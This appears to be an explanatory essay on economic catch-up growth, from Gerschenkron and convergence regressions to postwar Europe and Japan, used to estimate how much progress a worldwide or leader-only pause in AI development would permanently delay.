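# Catch-up to a known technology frontier versus delay at the frontier itself

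## Catch-up growth and the technology frontier

Catch-up growth happens when a country adopts methods that a more advanced country already uses, and so grows faster than the advanced country. Western Europe and Japan after 1945, and South Korea a little later, are the standard examples. In their best decades, such countries grew by roughly 5 to 10 per cent a year, while income per person in the United States rose by about 2 per cent. Economists have studied the pattern since the 1950s, mostly to learn why some poor countries become rich and others stay poor.

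Catch-up growth is also relevant to proposals to slow or halt AI development, because the harm from a halt depends partly on how much of the lost progress the world could recover afterwards. Countries that had been decades behind the technology frontier made up much of the distance within a generation, but they did so largely by copying what others had already developed. If the whole world stopped AI development for five years, there would be no one ahead to copy, so it might not recover the lost progress in the same way.

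Suppose two bakeries each baked 100 loaves per worker per day ten years ago. One spent the decade trying out ovens, doughs and shift patterns, gave up on most of them, and now bakes 300. Its methods are the *technology frontier*, the most advanced methods in actual use anywhere at a given time, so it is the *leader*. The other still bakes 100 and is a *follower*, a party behind the frontier that can learn from the leader. Its *lag* is ten years, because the leader was baking 100 loaves ten years ago. If the follower buys the same oven, hires one of the leader's bakers and reaches 300 loaves in three years, its output per worker will have grown by about 44 per cent a year without any experiments, compared with about 12 per cent a year for the leader over its decade of experiments. This fast growth ends once the follower does everything the leader does. It must then either experiment for itself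 or wait for the leader to improve.

The follower also needs money for the oven, wiring that can carry the load, and staff who understand what the new baker is telling them. Economists call the skills, institutions and equipment needed to use borrowed technology *absorptive capacity*. In a model by Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004), a country's entrepreneurs need a minimum level of skill to use modern research methods, and that minimum depends on where the frontier is, so a country can fall too far behind to copy.

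### Gerschenkron's latecomers

The classic account of the follower's position comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, in a 1952 essay that became the opening chapter of his book *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He argued that a backward country may develop differently because it is backward, and that speed is one of the differences. He therefore thought Marx was half right to claim that the industrially advanced country shows the less developed one a picture of its own future. Germany, for example, did follow England's path in the second half of the nineteenth century.

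The latecomer borrows a stock of finished technology, which Gerschenkron called a "backlog of technological innovations". The larger the backlog, the more the latecomer stands to gain from industrialising, and the better the machines it can start with. Later writers named this the *advantage of backwardness*. The latecomer tends to borrow in the industries where technology has advanced most. St John explains in *Gerschenkron’s Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness* (2021) that in the nineteenth century these were blast furnaces and mechanical and electrical engineering, much more than textiles, so Germany and Russia leaned towards heavy industry, whereas Britain had begun with cotton.

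Gerschenkron argued that backward countries industrialise in a spurt, rather than by borrowing one machine at a time, because the obstacles are large and the benefits of a small start are small. Industrial processes depend on one another, and many cannot be introduced in small pieces. A half-built railway is of little use, for example, and a finished one needs coal, iron and freight. The gap between what a backward country's economy does and what it could do can therefore widen for decades. He called this gap "tension", and expected industrialisation to begin only once the tension was strong enough to overcome the obstacles, at which point many changes would happen at once. The growth rates that St John gives for the periods of rapid industrialisation fit the idea: 2 to 3 per cent a year for British industry, around 6 for German, and 8 for Russian in the 1890s. Italy fits less well, because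 it was more backward than Germany but its industry grew by only 6.7 per cent a year between 1896 and 1908. Gerschenkron blamed the government's preference for textiles and iron over engineering, and railways that had been built too early to help the spurt.

A latecomer also lacks many of the things that had helped Britain, such as private savings, a disciplined workforce and experienced managers. Gerschenkron argued that a country could find substitutes for these things, which earlier writers had treated as prerequisites, and that the more backward the country was, the more centralised the substitutes would be. English factories financed themselves. In moderately backward France and Germany, investment banks raised the capital, and the German banks also helped run the firms. In Russia even the banks were too weak, so the state supported industry with subsidies, government orders and the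 Trans-Siberian railway. Latecomers also used machines to make up for the shortage of disciplined workers, and built very large plants to make the most of their few good managers.

The evidence for this part of the theory is mixed. Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization*, compared bank assets with national product in eight countries during their spurts. The ratio grew fastest where Gerschenkron would have expected, by 6.3 per cent a year in Germany against 2.4 in England and 1.3 in Russia, although France was an exception. But twenty years into the spurt, German bank assets were only 16 per cent of national product, compared with 30 per cent in England and 23 in Russia, which is evidence against his theory. Good thought that countries had taken up banking gradually throughout the century, whether or not they were industrialising,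 and that German banks grew quickly because they were themselves catching up.

A deeper complaint is that "tension" explains very little. St John points out that Gerschenkron never says how the gap between actual and possible output leads to action. Somebody in a ministry or a bank has to decide to close it. Fishlow, in his review essay *Alexander Gerschenkron* (2003), adds that the many countries where development failed have no central place in the theory. Both objections seem right, and they count against treating catch-up as a force that starts automatically after a delay. Gerschenkron himself saw the backlog as only an opportunity, which countries could leave unused for a long time.

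### Barsby's test

Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, was, as far as he knew, the first to quantify Gerschenkron's thesis. He dated the start of the spurt in six countries: France in 1829, then Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Russia, and finally Italy in 1896. He ranked them by backwardness using three measures: income per person relative to England, the share of workers in farming, and how late the spurt came. He then checked whether those rankings matched the countries' rankings on three of Gerschenkron's predictions. He left out England because a pioneer "could not be a follower", so a theory about borrowed technology did not apply to it.

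Gardiner reports in *How far can Gerschenkron’s theory of Economic Backwardness be applied* (2022) that two of the predictions fit the evidence well. Manufacturing grew faster in more backward countries, and those countries put more weight on producers' goods (machinery and materials rather than consumer goods). The third prediction, that farm productivity would grow more slowly in more backward countries, failed.

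Even the successes need some care, because with six countries a rank correlation has to be very high before it means much. The later a country's spurt, the lower its manufacturing output per person when the spurt began (a rank correlation of −0.89), and it is easier to double a small industry than a large one. Six countries are too few to separate the effect of backwardness from the effect of starting with little industry. Barsby also found that the late starters already leaned towards producers' goods before the spurt, with a correlation of 0.94 between lateness and the initial share. He concluded that these countries had gone through "a gradual assimilation of technology" before they grew fast. If so, the spurt rested on decades of slower borrowing that the headline growth rates leave out.

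The thesis fit the evidence less well outside Europe. Gerschenkron warned in 1967 against extending it to the rest of the world, and Barsby tried in 1973 and concluded that it could not be extended. Gardiner reached the same conclusion in a school prize essay on five countries. India ranked as the most backward of the five on two of three measures, yet its manufacturing grew by only 39 per cent in the ten years after 1982. China, next to it in the ranking, more than quadrupled its industrial output in the decade after 1980.

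### Conditional convergence

Later economists dropped the spurts and asked a simpler question of much larger samples: do poor economies grow faster than rich ones? The standard treatment is by Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992), in *Convergence*. They estimated an equation of this form:

(1/T) · log[y(T) / y(0)] = B − [(1 − e^(−βT)) / T] · log y(0) + u

The left-hand side is an economy's average yearly growth in income per person over T years. On the right, y(0) is its initial income per person and u represents the accidents of history. β, the number of interest, is the speed of convergence. If β is positive, growth falls as the log of initial income rises. If β is 0.02 and T is 25 years, a country that starts with half the income of an otherwise identical neighbour will grow about 1.1 percentage points a year faster, and one that starts with a tenth will grow about 3.6 points faster.

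The qualification "otherwise identical" matters because the term B contains the level of income an economy is heading for, as well as the rate at which technology improves. That level of income differs between countries because they differ in saving, schooling and the quality of their governments. Convergence is *conditional* when poorer economies grow faster only after allowing for such differences. Barro and Sala-i-Martin ran the regression with starting income alone and then with controls. For the countries, the controls were school enrolment, government consumption, political violence and a measure of market distortions. The table gives β in per cent a year.

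| Sample | Starting income only | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 98 countries, 1960–85 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| 20 OECD countries, 1960–85 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 48 US states, 1963–86 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

In the raw data for the 98 countries, rich countries grew slightly faster than poor ones, the opposite of catch-up. The 2 per cent convergence rate appears only with the controls. The controls hardly change the estimate for the US states, which share a currency, a legal system and much else.

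Later estimates have stayed close to this figure. Barro (2012), in *Convergence and Modernization Revisited*, put the rate between 1.7 and 2.4 per cent a year, using one sample that begins in the 1960s and another that goes back to the late nineteenth century, and called 2 per cent an "iron-law" rate. The gap (in logs) shrinks in proportion to e^(−βt), so at 2 per cent a year, closing half of it takes ln 2 / 0.02, or about 35 years, and closing three quarters takes about 70. The World Bank's *Global Productivity* puts most estimates between 1 and 3 per cent. Its own estimate for the most recent decade it covers is 1.5 per cent, which implies a half-life of nearly 50 years.

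The gap here is between a country's current income and the level it is heading toward, which may be well below the leader's. Barro and Sala-i-Martin calculate that sub-Saharan Africa should have grown by more than 6 per cent a year between 1960 and 1985 if it had been heading toward the same income level as the United States. It actually grew by 0.8 per cent a year. Under the average rule, then, a very poor country with nearly everything else in order can grow at the lower end of the 5 to 10 per cent range. The fastest periods of growth were well above the rule, and many countries never came near it.

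### Two sources of convergence

Poor economies might grow faster than rich ones for two reasons. One is capital accumulation. The first lorry in a town adds more to output than the thousandth lorry in a city, so a country with little capital earns a high return on each addition and grows quickly until returns fall. This growth doesn't require a more advanced country to learn from. For example, a country whose factories have burned down can rebuild them from its own old plans. The other reason is that poor economies can copy technology, which does require a more advanced country.

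Barro and Sala-i-Martin say their data do not allow them to separate diminishing returns to capital from the spread of technology as sources of convergence. If capital included only physical capital, with its usual share of about 35 per cent of income, they calculate that the convergence rate β would be 12.6 per cent a year and half the gap would close in five and a half years. Actual convergence is several times slower. They can bring the model close to the data by counting education and skills as capital too, which raises the share to 80 per cent and the half-life to 27 years. But even if returns to capital did not diminish, they note, the spread of technology could produce convergence by itself.

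Three years later, in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (1995), Barro and Sala-i-Martin modeled followers that grow faster because copying is cheaper than inventing, at least over some range. Copying then gets more expensive, presumably as the ideas that are easy to copy run out, and the followers slow down. The result is conditional convergence, the same pattern that capital accumulation would produce. In the long run, though, discoveries in the leading economies determine the growth rate of the whole world.

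Other studies try to measure the two sources directly. Kumar and Russell's *Technological Change, Technological Catch-up, and Capital Deepening* divides growth in output per worker into shifts of the world frontier, movement towards or away from it, and capital accumulation. Verma's *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) finds that between 1980 and 2000 poor countries gained on rich ones in physical and human capital but fell further behind in total factor productivity. This is the part of output that capital and labour do not account for, and it is commonly used as a rough measure of technology. The two trends cancelled out, and incomes began to converge only after 2000, when poor countries started to catch up in productivity as well. A 2 per cent convergence rate, or even a 10 per cent growth rate, therefore does not by itself show how much of a country's growth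 depended on other countries being ahead of it.

This is the part that matters for a delay in AI, as the bakeries show. Suppose the follower closes for two years while the leader keeps experimenting. When the follower reopens, it can copy two more years of tested methods from the leader, and with enough absorptive capacity this will take much less than two years. Now suppose that the leader is the one to stop experimenting for two years, and that no other bakery is ahead of it. This is a *halt* at the frontier (a *slowdown* would only reduce the pace, and a *pause* is a halt meant to be temporary). When the leader starts again, there is nothing next door to copy. If it returns to its old pace, it will stay two years behind its earlier path, a *permanent delay*, unless useful work continued elsewhere during the halt. For example, the oven makers may have kept improving their ovens, or a bakery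 abroad or one working in secret may have continued the experiments.

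## What a simple model predicts when the frontier stops

How much of a delay the world can recover depends on what people went on discovering during the halt, and on how quickly everyone else could take it up. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, found a simple way to keep these two things apart. They wanted to explain why education might matter for growth. Better-educated American farmers adopted profitable new techniques earlier than other farmers, and Nelson and Phelps thought this was because they were better at telling promising ideas from unpromising ones. (They conceded that some of these farmers may just have come from prosperous, progressive families.)

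The model's *theoretical level of technology*, T, is the level an economy would reach if everyone adopted the best available techniques immediately. The level in use, A, is lower. T differs slightly from the technology frontier because it also counts techniques that people know about but nobody uses yet. If a university publishes a better way to bake bread and no bakery has tried it, T has risen but the frontier has not.

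Nelson and Phelps wrote down two models. In one, the technology in use today is the best that was available w years ago, and education shortens w. If discovery stopped, such an economy would go on improving for w years while it worked through the last discoveries, and would then stop too. In the other, which they thought somewhat more realistic, A grows faster the further it is behind:

growth rate of A = Φ · (T − A) / A

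Φ rises with education. If T grows at a steady rate, the gap adjusts until A grows at the same rate. If T does not grow, the gap and A's growth rate both shrink towards zero. Nelson and Phelps gave this case a single sentence, since they were mainly interested in economies whose technology was improving. They called both models "excessively simple" and took the growth of T as given.

Sixty years later, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson built a fuller model on a similar idea in *Technology and Economic Development* (2026). Firms in a country behind the frontier pay to adopt techniques from it, and the same spending buys more progress the further behind the country is. In the long run the country grows at the frontier's rate, whatever its schools, courts and banks are like. If it grew more slowly, it would fall so far behind that copying would become very cheap, and its growth would pick up. If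 it grew faster, its growth would slow as it ran out of things to copy. Better institutions make a country grow faster for a while and bring it closer to the frontier, but they don't raise its growth rate permanently. The model contains no capital, so all the catch-up comes from copying, which is the part of convergence that economists find hard to isolate in the data.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that every follower would close the whole gap if the frontier stopped. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the frontier always grows, but their formula can easily be solved with zero growth. With the values they use to draw a diagram, including frontier growth of 1.5 per cent a year, a country settles at 55 per cent of the frontier's technology. If the frontier stopped, that country would close the gap. A country where adoption was half as profitable would settle at 29 per cent, and after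 a stop it would rise only to about 68 per cent, because the remaining techniques would cost its firms more than they were worth.

### One equation for all the cases

A single equation is enough to compare different kinds of halt. It is an illustration, not an estimate:

growth rate of A = h + φ(ln T − ln A)

The follower's growth rate is the sum of two parts. The first is h, the rate at which it would grow through its own inventions if it had nobody to copy. (Nelson and Phelps used h for education.) The second is growth from copying, which equals the gap between T and A, measured in logs, multiplied by the copying speed φ. T normally grows at a rate g. Suppose the best available methods yield 300 loaves per worker (T), a bakery makes 100 per worker (A), h is zero and φ is 0.1 a year. The gap is ln 3, or about 1.1, so the bakery's output per worker grows by about 11 per cent a year.

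*Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) combines invention and copying in this way and compares several formulas for the copying part. In Nelson and Phelps's formula, the contribution of copying rises without limit as the follower falls behind. In the logistic formula it levels off, so a follower that invents little and copies slowly can keep losing ground. A logarithmic formula lies between the two. The choice hardly matters for small gaps but matters more for large ones. When A is 90 per cent of T, the Nelson–Phelps, logarithmic and logistic formulas multiply φ by 0.11, 0.105 and 0.10 respectively. When A is a third of T, they multiply it by 2, 1.1 and 0.67.

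Benhabib and Spiegel's data, for 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, favoured the logistic formula. The logarithmic one therefore probably overstates how fast countries that are very far behind catch up, but with it each answer below takes only one line.

### When the best available methods stop improving

Suppose T stops growing and the follower invents nothing, so h is zero. The follower then grows at φ times the gap, and the gap shrinks by the same amount, so it halves every ln 2/φ years.

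At a copying speed φ of 0.1 a year, each halving takes about seven years. The bakery that started at 100 loaves makes 173 after seven years and 228 after fourteen, but never more than 300. Its growth rate falls from 11 per cent to 5.5 and then to 2.7 over those fourteen years. If φ were 0.02, in line with the 2 per cent convergence rate between countries, each halving would take 35 years.

Seven years after the last discovery anywhere, the follower in this example is still growing by more than 5 per cent a year. Fast catch-up growth is therefore not evidence that the frontier is moving or that it could restart quickly.

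### When some work continues during a halt

Now suppose that everyone who uses the technology stops adopting anything new for D years, but T keeps growing at a lower rate, g′. This could happen because university researchers still publish, for example, or because a foreign or secret project continues. After the halt, T grows at g again.

During the halt T rises by g′D, when it would otherwise have risen by gD. It never makes up the difference, because afterwards it grows only as fast as it did before. At the normal pace, a shortfall of (g − g′)D takes (g − g′)D/g years to cover, so the permanent delay is

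D(1 − g′/g)

The users of the technology end up late by the same amount. When the halt ends, their gap to T is wider than usual by g′D, the progress that accumulated while they stood still, so they grow faster than normal until they have made up g′D and the gap is back to its usual size. If the halt lasts three years and other work continues at a third of the normal pace, they recover one of the three years and end up two years late.

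The copying speed φ does not appear in the formula. Faster copying lets the users recover the one recoverable year sooner, but they still lose the other two. At a copying speed of 1 a year, they would have recovered half of that year about eight months after the halt.

In the famous cases of catch-up growth, one country stops while the rest of the world carries on at full pace, so g′ equals g and the permanent delay is zero. If all useful work stops everywhere, g′ is zero and the delay is the full D years. The formula also covers a worldwide slowdown in which nobody stops. For example, three years at two thirds of the normal pace delay progress by one year.

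The delay depends heavily on what counts towards g′. Nelson and Phelps defined T as the techniques "available to innovators", so a secret discovery counts towards T only once other people can use it. If a secret laboratory continues at a third of the normal rate of progress and its results never get out, its owner loses two years out of three and everyone else loses all three. If the results leak a year after the halt, everyone else gets them late, but the final delay is still two years.

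### When only the leader stops

Suppose instead that the leader stops at T while a follower carries on. Before the stop, the follower was keeping pace with a lag of L, so it was growing at g and the gap was gL, the progress the leader makes in a time L. Putting these values into the equation gives g = h + φgL, where h is the follower's own rate of invention, so the copying speed is φ = (1 − h/g)/L.

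Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at a rate of h + φ × gap. At first this equals g, but it falls towards h as less and less remains to be copied. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the time the follower needs to draw level:

L · ln(g/h) / (1 − h/g)

Once the frontier stops, the follower always takes longer than the lag to catch up. The narrowest lag Epoch AI has measured between Chinese and American AI models since 2023 is four months. With that lag, the follower takes about 5.5 months to catch up if it invents at half the leader's pace and 7.4 months if it invents at a quarter. A follower that only copies keeps getting closer but never catches up.

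The table also includes a second calculation, in which the leader halts for twelve months and the follower continues at its own rate h after drawing level. When the leader resumes, it immediately copies whatever the follower has added and returns to its old pace.

| Follower's own rate of invention | Months until it draws level | Permanent delay to the frontier, in months |
|---|---|---|
| equal to g | 4.0 | 4.0 |
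| three quarters of g | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| half of g | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| a quarter of g | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| a tenth of g | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| zero | never | 12.0 |

The follower can thus be very close behind a halted leader and still do little to keep the frontier moving. A follower that invents at half the leader's pace catches up in five and a half months, yet the frontier ends up nearly nine months late. Until it catches up, the follower only repeats what the leader has already done, and after that it has nobody to copy.

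*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives the same catch-up time for a halted AI leader and uses it to estimate how much of the follower's earlier progress came from copying. If the follower needs twelve months to catch up, an original lead of four, six or eight months implies that copying supplied 94, 80 or 58 per cent of its progress before the halt. The estimate depends heavily on the lead, and both the leads and the twelve months are forecasters' judgments, not measurements. In Gan's main scenario, with a six-month lag and AI that increasingly speeds up its own development, the share is 81 per cent. Once the follower draws level with the leader, its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full-speed pace.

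Gan also considers a leader that slows down instead of stopping. If the leader still moves at least as fast as the follower's own rate of invention, the follower never overtakes it, but the lead shrinks. In the four-month example with h at half of g, if the leader slowed to three quarters of its old pace, its lead would fall towards two months of progress at the old pace. If it stayed below half its old pace, it would eventually lose the lead.

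### What the model leaves out

The copying speed φ is constant in the equation, although copying probably gets more expensive near the frontier, as Barro and Sala-i-Martin assumed. If φ halved once the follower had closed half the gap, the times of 5.5 and 7.4 months would rise to 5.9 and 8.5. The follower that invents less is delayed more because it closes more of the remaining gap by copying.

A bigger problem is that h may depend on the leader. A follower's researchers may use the leader's products in their own work, so some of what looks like independent invention would fade after the leader stopped. Suppose a follower four months behind seems to invent at half the leader's pace, but half of that disappears when the leader stops. It would then need 8.8 months to catch up, not 5.5. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that a slowdown by American companies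 would slow Chinese ones too. The Chinese companies would have weaker American models for *distillation*, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, and worse algorithms to steal. The opposite is also possible, since a follower that sees a chance to take the lead may spend more on research, but the equation includes neither effect.

Skills can also decay during a halt. In Nelson and Phelps's models, education has a positive long-run return only while technology is improving, which suggests that firms would have less reason to keep people whose job is to follow new developments. Teams may break up, and knowledge they never wrote down could be lost. If these losses held T to half its old growth rate in the first year after the three-year halt above, the permanent delay would be two and a half years instead of two.

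The equation also leaves out equipment, which could bias the results in either direction. A follower may understand a method perfectly but be unable to buy the machines for it, and so copy more slowly than its skills would allow. But machines can also keep improving while research is stopped. Economists and AI researchers use the term *overhang* for progress in inputs, such as hardware, that builds up during a halt and that developers could use quickly afterwards.

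An overhang can greatly speed up progress after a pause. Gan assumes that the computing power available for AI doubles every six months whether or not companies pause. At full speed, the advance from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field would take 18 months. By Gan's equations, it would take only 11.2 months after a twelve-month pause and 6.5 months after a two-year pause. The pauses would therefore delay the end point by about 5 and 12.5 months respectively, so developers would recover roughly half of the lost time even with nobody to copy. For the same reason, a follower that began advancing two years into a joint pause would reach the halted leader in 5.7 months, compared with 12 months if it began at the start of the pause.

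These figures depend on the assumption that companies would keep buying chips at the old rate while the rules stopped them from training better models. Gan acknowledges that a pause could change the incentive to invest. If companies bought fewer chips, the overhang would be smaller and the permanent delay longer.

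## Western Europe and Japan after 1945

The postwar boom is the best-documented case of follower countries closing the gap on a leader that was still growing. Between 1950 and 1973, income per person grew almost sixfold in Japan and threefold in West Germany, while in the United States it rose by three quarters. The table uses the historical estimates that Angus Maddison began and the Maddison Project (2023) now maintains. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) explains that, for years before 1990, the current release still compares countries at 1990 purchasing power, as Maddison did.

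| Country | Growth of GDP per person, 1950–73 (% a year) | Level in 1950 (US = 100) | Level in 1973 (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8.1 | 20 | 69 |
| West Germany | 5.0 | 45 | 79 |
| Italy | 4.9 | 37 | 64 |
| France | 4.0 | 54 | 77 |
| United States | 2.5 | 100 | 100 |

GDP per person also depends on how many people work and for how long, so output per hour is a better guide to the technology gap. Abramovitz's *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986) compared fifteen industrial countries with the United States. Their output per hour averaged 46 per cent of the US level in 1950 and 69 per cent in 1973.

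### How the gap arose

Some of these countries' catch-up after 1950 recovered ground they had recently lost. In 1938 the fifteen had averaged 61 per cent of American output per hour. By 1950 their gap with the United States had widened by 39 per cent, and the poorer countries had fallen back the most.

*Prosperity and Depression in the European Economy during the Interwar Years (1913-1950)* describes Europe's growth in this period as "rather poor". Abramovitz thought that catch-up should have become much stronger after 1913, because by then the follower countries had more industry and better-educated workers. Instead they had a world war, a decade of financial trouble, the Depression and new barriers to trade. The United States also had advantages that were hard to copy. The most profitable new methods of the time saved labour, used a lot of capital and raw materials, and worked best on a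 large scale. They suited the United States because it had plentiful land and minerals and a huge market of people who wanted much the same goods.

Meanwhile American technology kept advancing, even during the Depression. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economic historian Alexander Field compared 1929 with 1941, when the economy had largely recovered. Private output outside farming was roughly a third higher in 1941, although firms used hardly any more labour or capital. He estimated that total factor productivity had grown by 2.3 per cent a year, faster than in the postwar boom. Industrial laboratories more than doubled their research staff between 1933 and 1940, and new roads allowed lorries to carry goods that had depended on the railways.

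Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) later produced lower figures and rejected the claim that the 1930s were the century's fastest decade. But whether or not they were, Europe's later catch-up required only that American firms kept finding better methods while European firms could not use them.

In a worldwide halt, no country would keep advancing while the others stalled. If American engineers had also stopped in 1929, a European manager visiting Detroit in 1950 would have found roughly the technology of 1929. Europe would still have had a gap to close, since the United States was already ahead in 1929, but there would have been no inventions from the following two decades to adopt.

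### Abramovitz and social capability

Abramovitz explained catch-up by the age of the technology in each country's machines. Suppose productivity depends only on that technology. The leader always buys the best machines available, so its twenty-year-old machines contain twenty-year-old technology. The follower's twenty-year-old machines were already, say, fifteen years out of date when it bought them. If both countries now replace these machines with the best on the market, the leader gains twenty years of progress and the follower thirty-five. The follower's extra gain disappears as it modernises. The follower can also adopt better ways of organising firms and move surplus farm workers into industry.

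Backwardness is rarely just an accident, though, and whatever held a country back in the past is probably still there. Abramovitz said such countries lack "social capability", a term he took from Ohkawa and Rosovsky's work on Japan. Like absorptive capacity, it includes schooling, technical skill, and experience of running and financing large firms, but it also includes how far established firms, unions and officials can block newcomers. A country's potential for fast growth is greatest when it is technologically backward but socially advanced.

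Abramovitz admitted of social capability that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it". An economist risks inferring the capability from growth and then using it to explain the same growth. He was more confident about postwar Europe and Japan, which had plainly been able to use the best existing methods. They also had open markets, stable international money, governments that supported investment, and plenty of workers ready to leave the land. In his account, the combination of a large technological gap, the ability to close it and favourable conditions was exceptional.

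His evidence was rank correlations between initial productivity and later growth across sixteen countries, including the United States. A correlation of −1 would mean that the less productive a country was at the start, the faster it grew, without exception.

| Period | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | −0.59 |
| 1913–38 | −0.70 |
| 1938–50 | +0.48 |
| 1950–79 | −0.92 |
| 1870–1979 | −0.97 |

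The last figure is less impressive than it looks because all sixteen countries were rich by 1979, so those that had started poorest must have grown fastest. Abramovitz acknowledged this bias and doubted that a wider sample would show the same pattern. He also found that over the whole century the followers had converged on one another but, on average, had made no net gain on the United States. Their rapid growth after 1950 roughly made up the ground they had lost over the previous eighty years.

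He argued from these figures that if something prevented a country from using its opportunity to catch up, the opportunity grew and the country later advanced faster as a result. This could encourage anyone planning a delay, but it was true of Europe only because the leading country kept developing methods that Europe had not yet adopted.

### Italian firms and American methods

A study of individual firms gives more direct evidence of copying than national growth rates can. Between 1952 and 1958 the United States ran a Productivity Program in Italy as part of its Marshall Plan aid. It took Italian managers on training trips to American companies and helped Italian firms buy advanced American machines with subsidised loans.

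Good management makes firms more productive, but more productive firms are also more likely to adopt good management, as Giorcelli points out in ProMarket. Simply comparing the firms that took part with those that did not would therefore be misleading. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli 2019) avoids this problem by using an unexpected cut to the programme's budget. Of the 6,065 eligible manufacturing firms in five pilot regions, some that had wanted help lost their chance of it when the US government made the cut. These firms are the comparison group, because they had been just as keen as the firms that went ahead and the cut was not based on their merits.

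Firms that sent managers to America did better than the comparison group for at least fifteen years after the programme. Firms that received machines also did better, but their advantage levelled off. Firms gained more from each kind of help if they also had the other.

A machine contains the technology of the year it was built, which may be why the benefit of new machines levelled off. A manager who has learned how an American plant schedules work or tracks costs can keep applying those methods to new products and machines. The trips also cost far less than American companies had spent developing the methods over several decades.

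The study shows that copying worked, but not how much of Italy's growth came from it. Most Italian firms never took part, and many must have learned about American methods in other ways. If the excluded firms did too, the comparison understates the benefit.

### Rebuilding or copying?

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy thought the postwar boom came mainly from rebuilding, which does not depend on copying technology from a more advanced country. In his view, the war had pushed output far below its long-run trend, and fast growth would last until output returned to it. If he was right, postwar growth rates are much weaker evidence about copying than people usually assume.

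Dumke (1990) found that postwar growth was fastest in the countries whose output had fallen most between 1938 and 1948. Temin (2002), using data for fifteen Western European countries, found that the share of workers still in farming mattered more, because those workers could move to better-paid and more productive jobs in industry. Wartime losses had no clear effect in his results.

Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008), in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, repeated Temin's test with the same data and found that both wartime losses and farming mattered in the 1950s. They then measured the losses from 1941 to 1946, because they argued that Germany in 1938 had not fully recovered from earlier shocks. Wartime losses now explained more, and West Germany looked less unusual, as the part of its growth that the regression could not explain fell from 1.1 percentage points a year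 to about 0.6.

West German industry had more capacity in 1948 than in 1936, despite the bombing. Yet output fell by about two thirds in the year after mid-1944. Allied bombers had switched to power stations, synthetic fuel plants and railways, so coal could no longer get from the mines to the factories. Once coal and trains were available again, the factories could resume work with the equipment and methods they already had. In 1950, output per person was still 30 to 40 per cent below its 1941 level.

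Eichengreen and Ritschl also argue that other explanations account for too little of West Germany's growth. If the country had mainly been making up for a shortage of capital, standard theory implies that capital per worker would have grown three times as fast as output per worker. In fact the capital stock grew by 6 per cent a year and output by nearly 8. The move out of farming added at most 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, even on the generous assumption that farms lost no output when workers left. They also doubt that the war removed old restrictions, because much of the regulation of the 1930s survived, including midwives' legal monopoly over childbirth.

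Crafts (2018), in *The Golden Age of European Economic Growth*, infers from their work that rebuilding may have supplied as much as 3.5 points of West Germany's productivity growth of 5.4 per cent a year in the 1950s. That would leave about 1.9 points for everything else, including copying and the move out of farming. On this estimate, copying contributed less than a quarter of the country's 8 per cent growth in output.

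Vonyó (2008), in *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth*, extends the argument beyond Germany. He follows countries over time rather than comparing them once, and finds that reconstruction mostly explains the growth of the main Western industrial countries in the 1950s and 1960s, with help from a growing labour force. Crafts and Mills, in *Europe's Golden Age*, give copying a larger role. They study seventeen rich countries from the late nineteenth century to 1989 and attribute the boom to both catch-up and reconstruction. With one exception, Western European countries ended up richer than their growth before 1914 predicted, so they had done more than return to an old trend.

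A cruder test uses pre-war incomes and needs no regression. The table shows how income per person in 1950 compared with 1937, and how fast the gap with the United States, measured in logs as in the simple model, closed over the next 23 years.

| Country | Income in 1950 compared with 1937 | Share of the remaining gap closed each year, 1950–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 25% lower | 6.3% |
| West Germany | 17% lower (all of Germany) | 5.3% |
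| France | 16% higher | 3.7% |
| Italy | 14% higher | 3.5% |

Japan and West Germany, which had not yet regained their pre-war incomes, caught up fastest, as Jánossy's theory would predict. But France and Italy were already richer than before the war, and they still closed the gap much faster than the 2 per cent a year that Barro found in larger samples. Returning to the 1937 level accounts for only about a sixth of Japan's growth up to 1973, and returning to the 1941 level accounts for between a third and a half of West Germany's. The rest of the growth took both countries to incomes they had never had before.

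Much of the dispute is about what "rebuilding" means. In the narrow sense, a country regains an earlier level of output using methods it already knows. Jánossy and his followers mean a return to the *trend*, which keeps rising through the years of war and depression. Eichengreen and Ritschl extend Germany's growth path of 1900–13 forward and show that output per person eventually returned to it. By then the trend was far above any output per person that Germany had reached before. West German income per person in 1973 was about twice its 1941 level, and nobody could have produced so much with the methods of 1913. Part of what this literature calls reconstruction must therefore have been the adoption of newer methods, many of them American.

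In physical reconstruction, too, repair and improvement were hard to separate, because a new road on the site of a bombed one was both. Giorcelli and Bianchi's *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* compares Italian provinces that received different amounts of Marshall Plan money for rebuilding. Where the grants allowed more modernisation of infrastructure, farm output rose more and farmers invested more in labour-saving machines.

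Rebuilding, in the narrow sense of restoring what a country has lost, would do little to recover lost time after a halt. An AI company that stops for three years still has its models, its code and most of its knowledge when it restarts. It would need to rebuild only if the halt had broken up its teams or its supply of computers, and rebuilding would then bring it back only to where it had stopped.

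### The slowdown after 1973

Fast growth ended across Western Europe and Japan in the 1970s. Between 1973 and 1989, income per person grew by 2.9 per cent a year in Japan, 2.6 in Italy, about 2 in Germany and a little less in France. American growth fell from 2.5 to 2.0 per cent.

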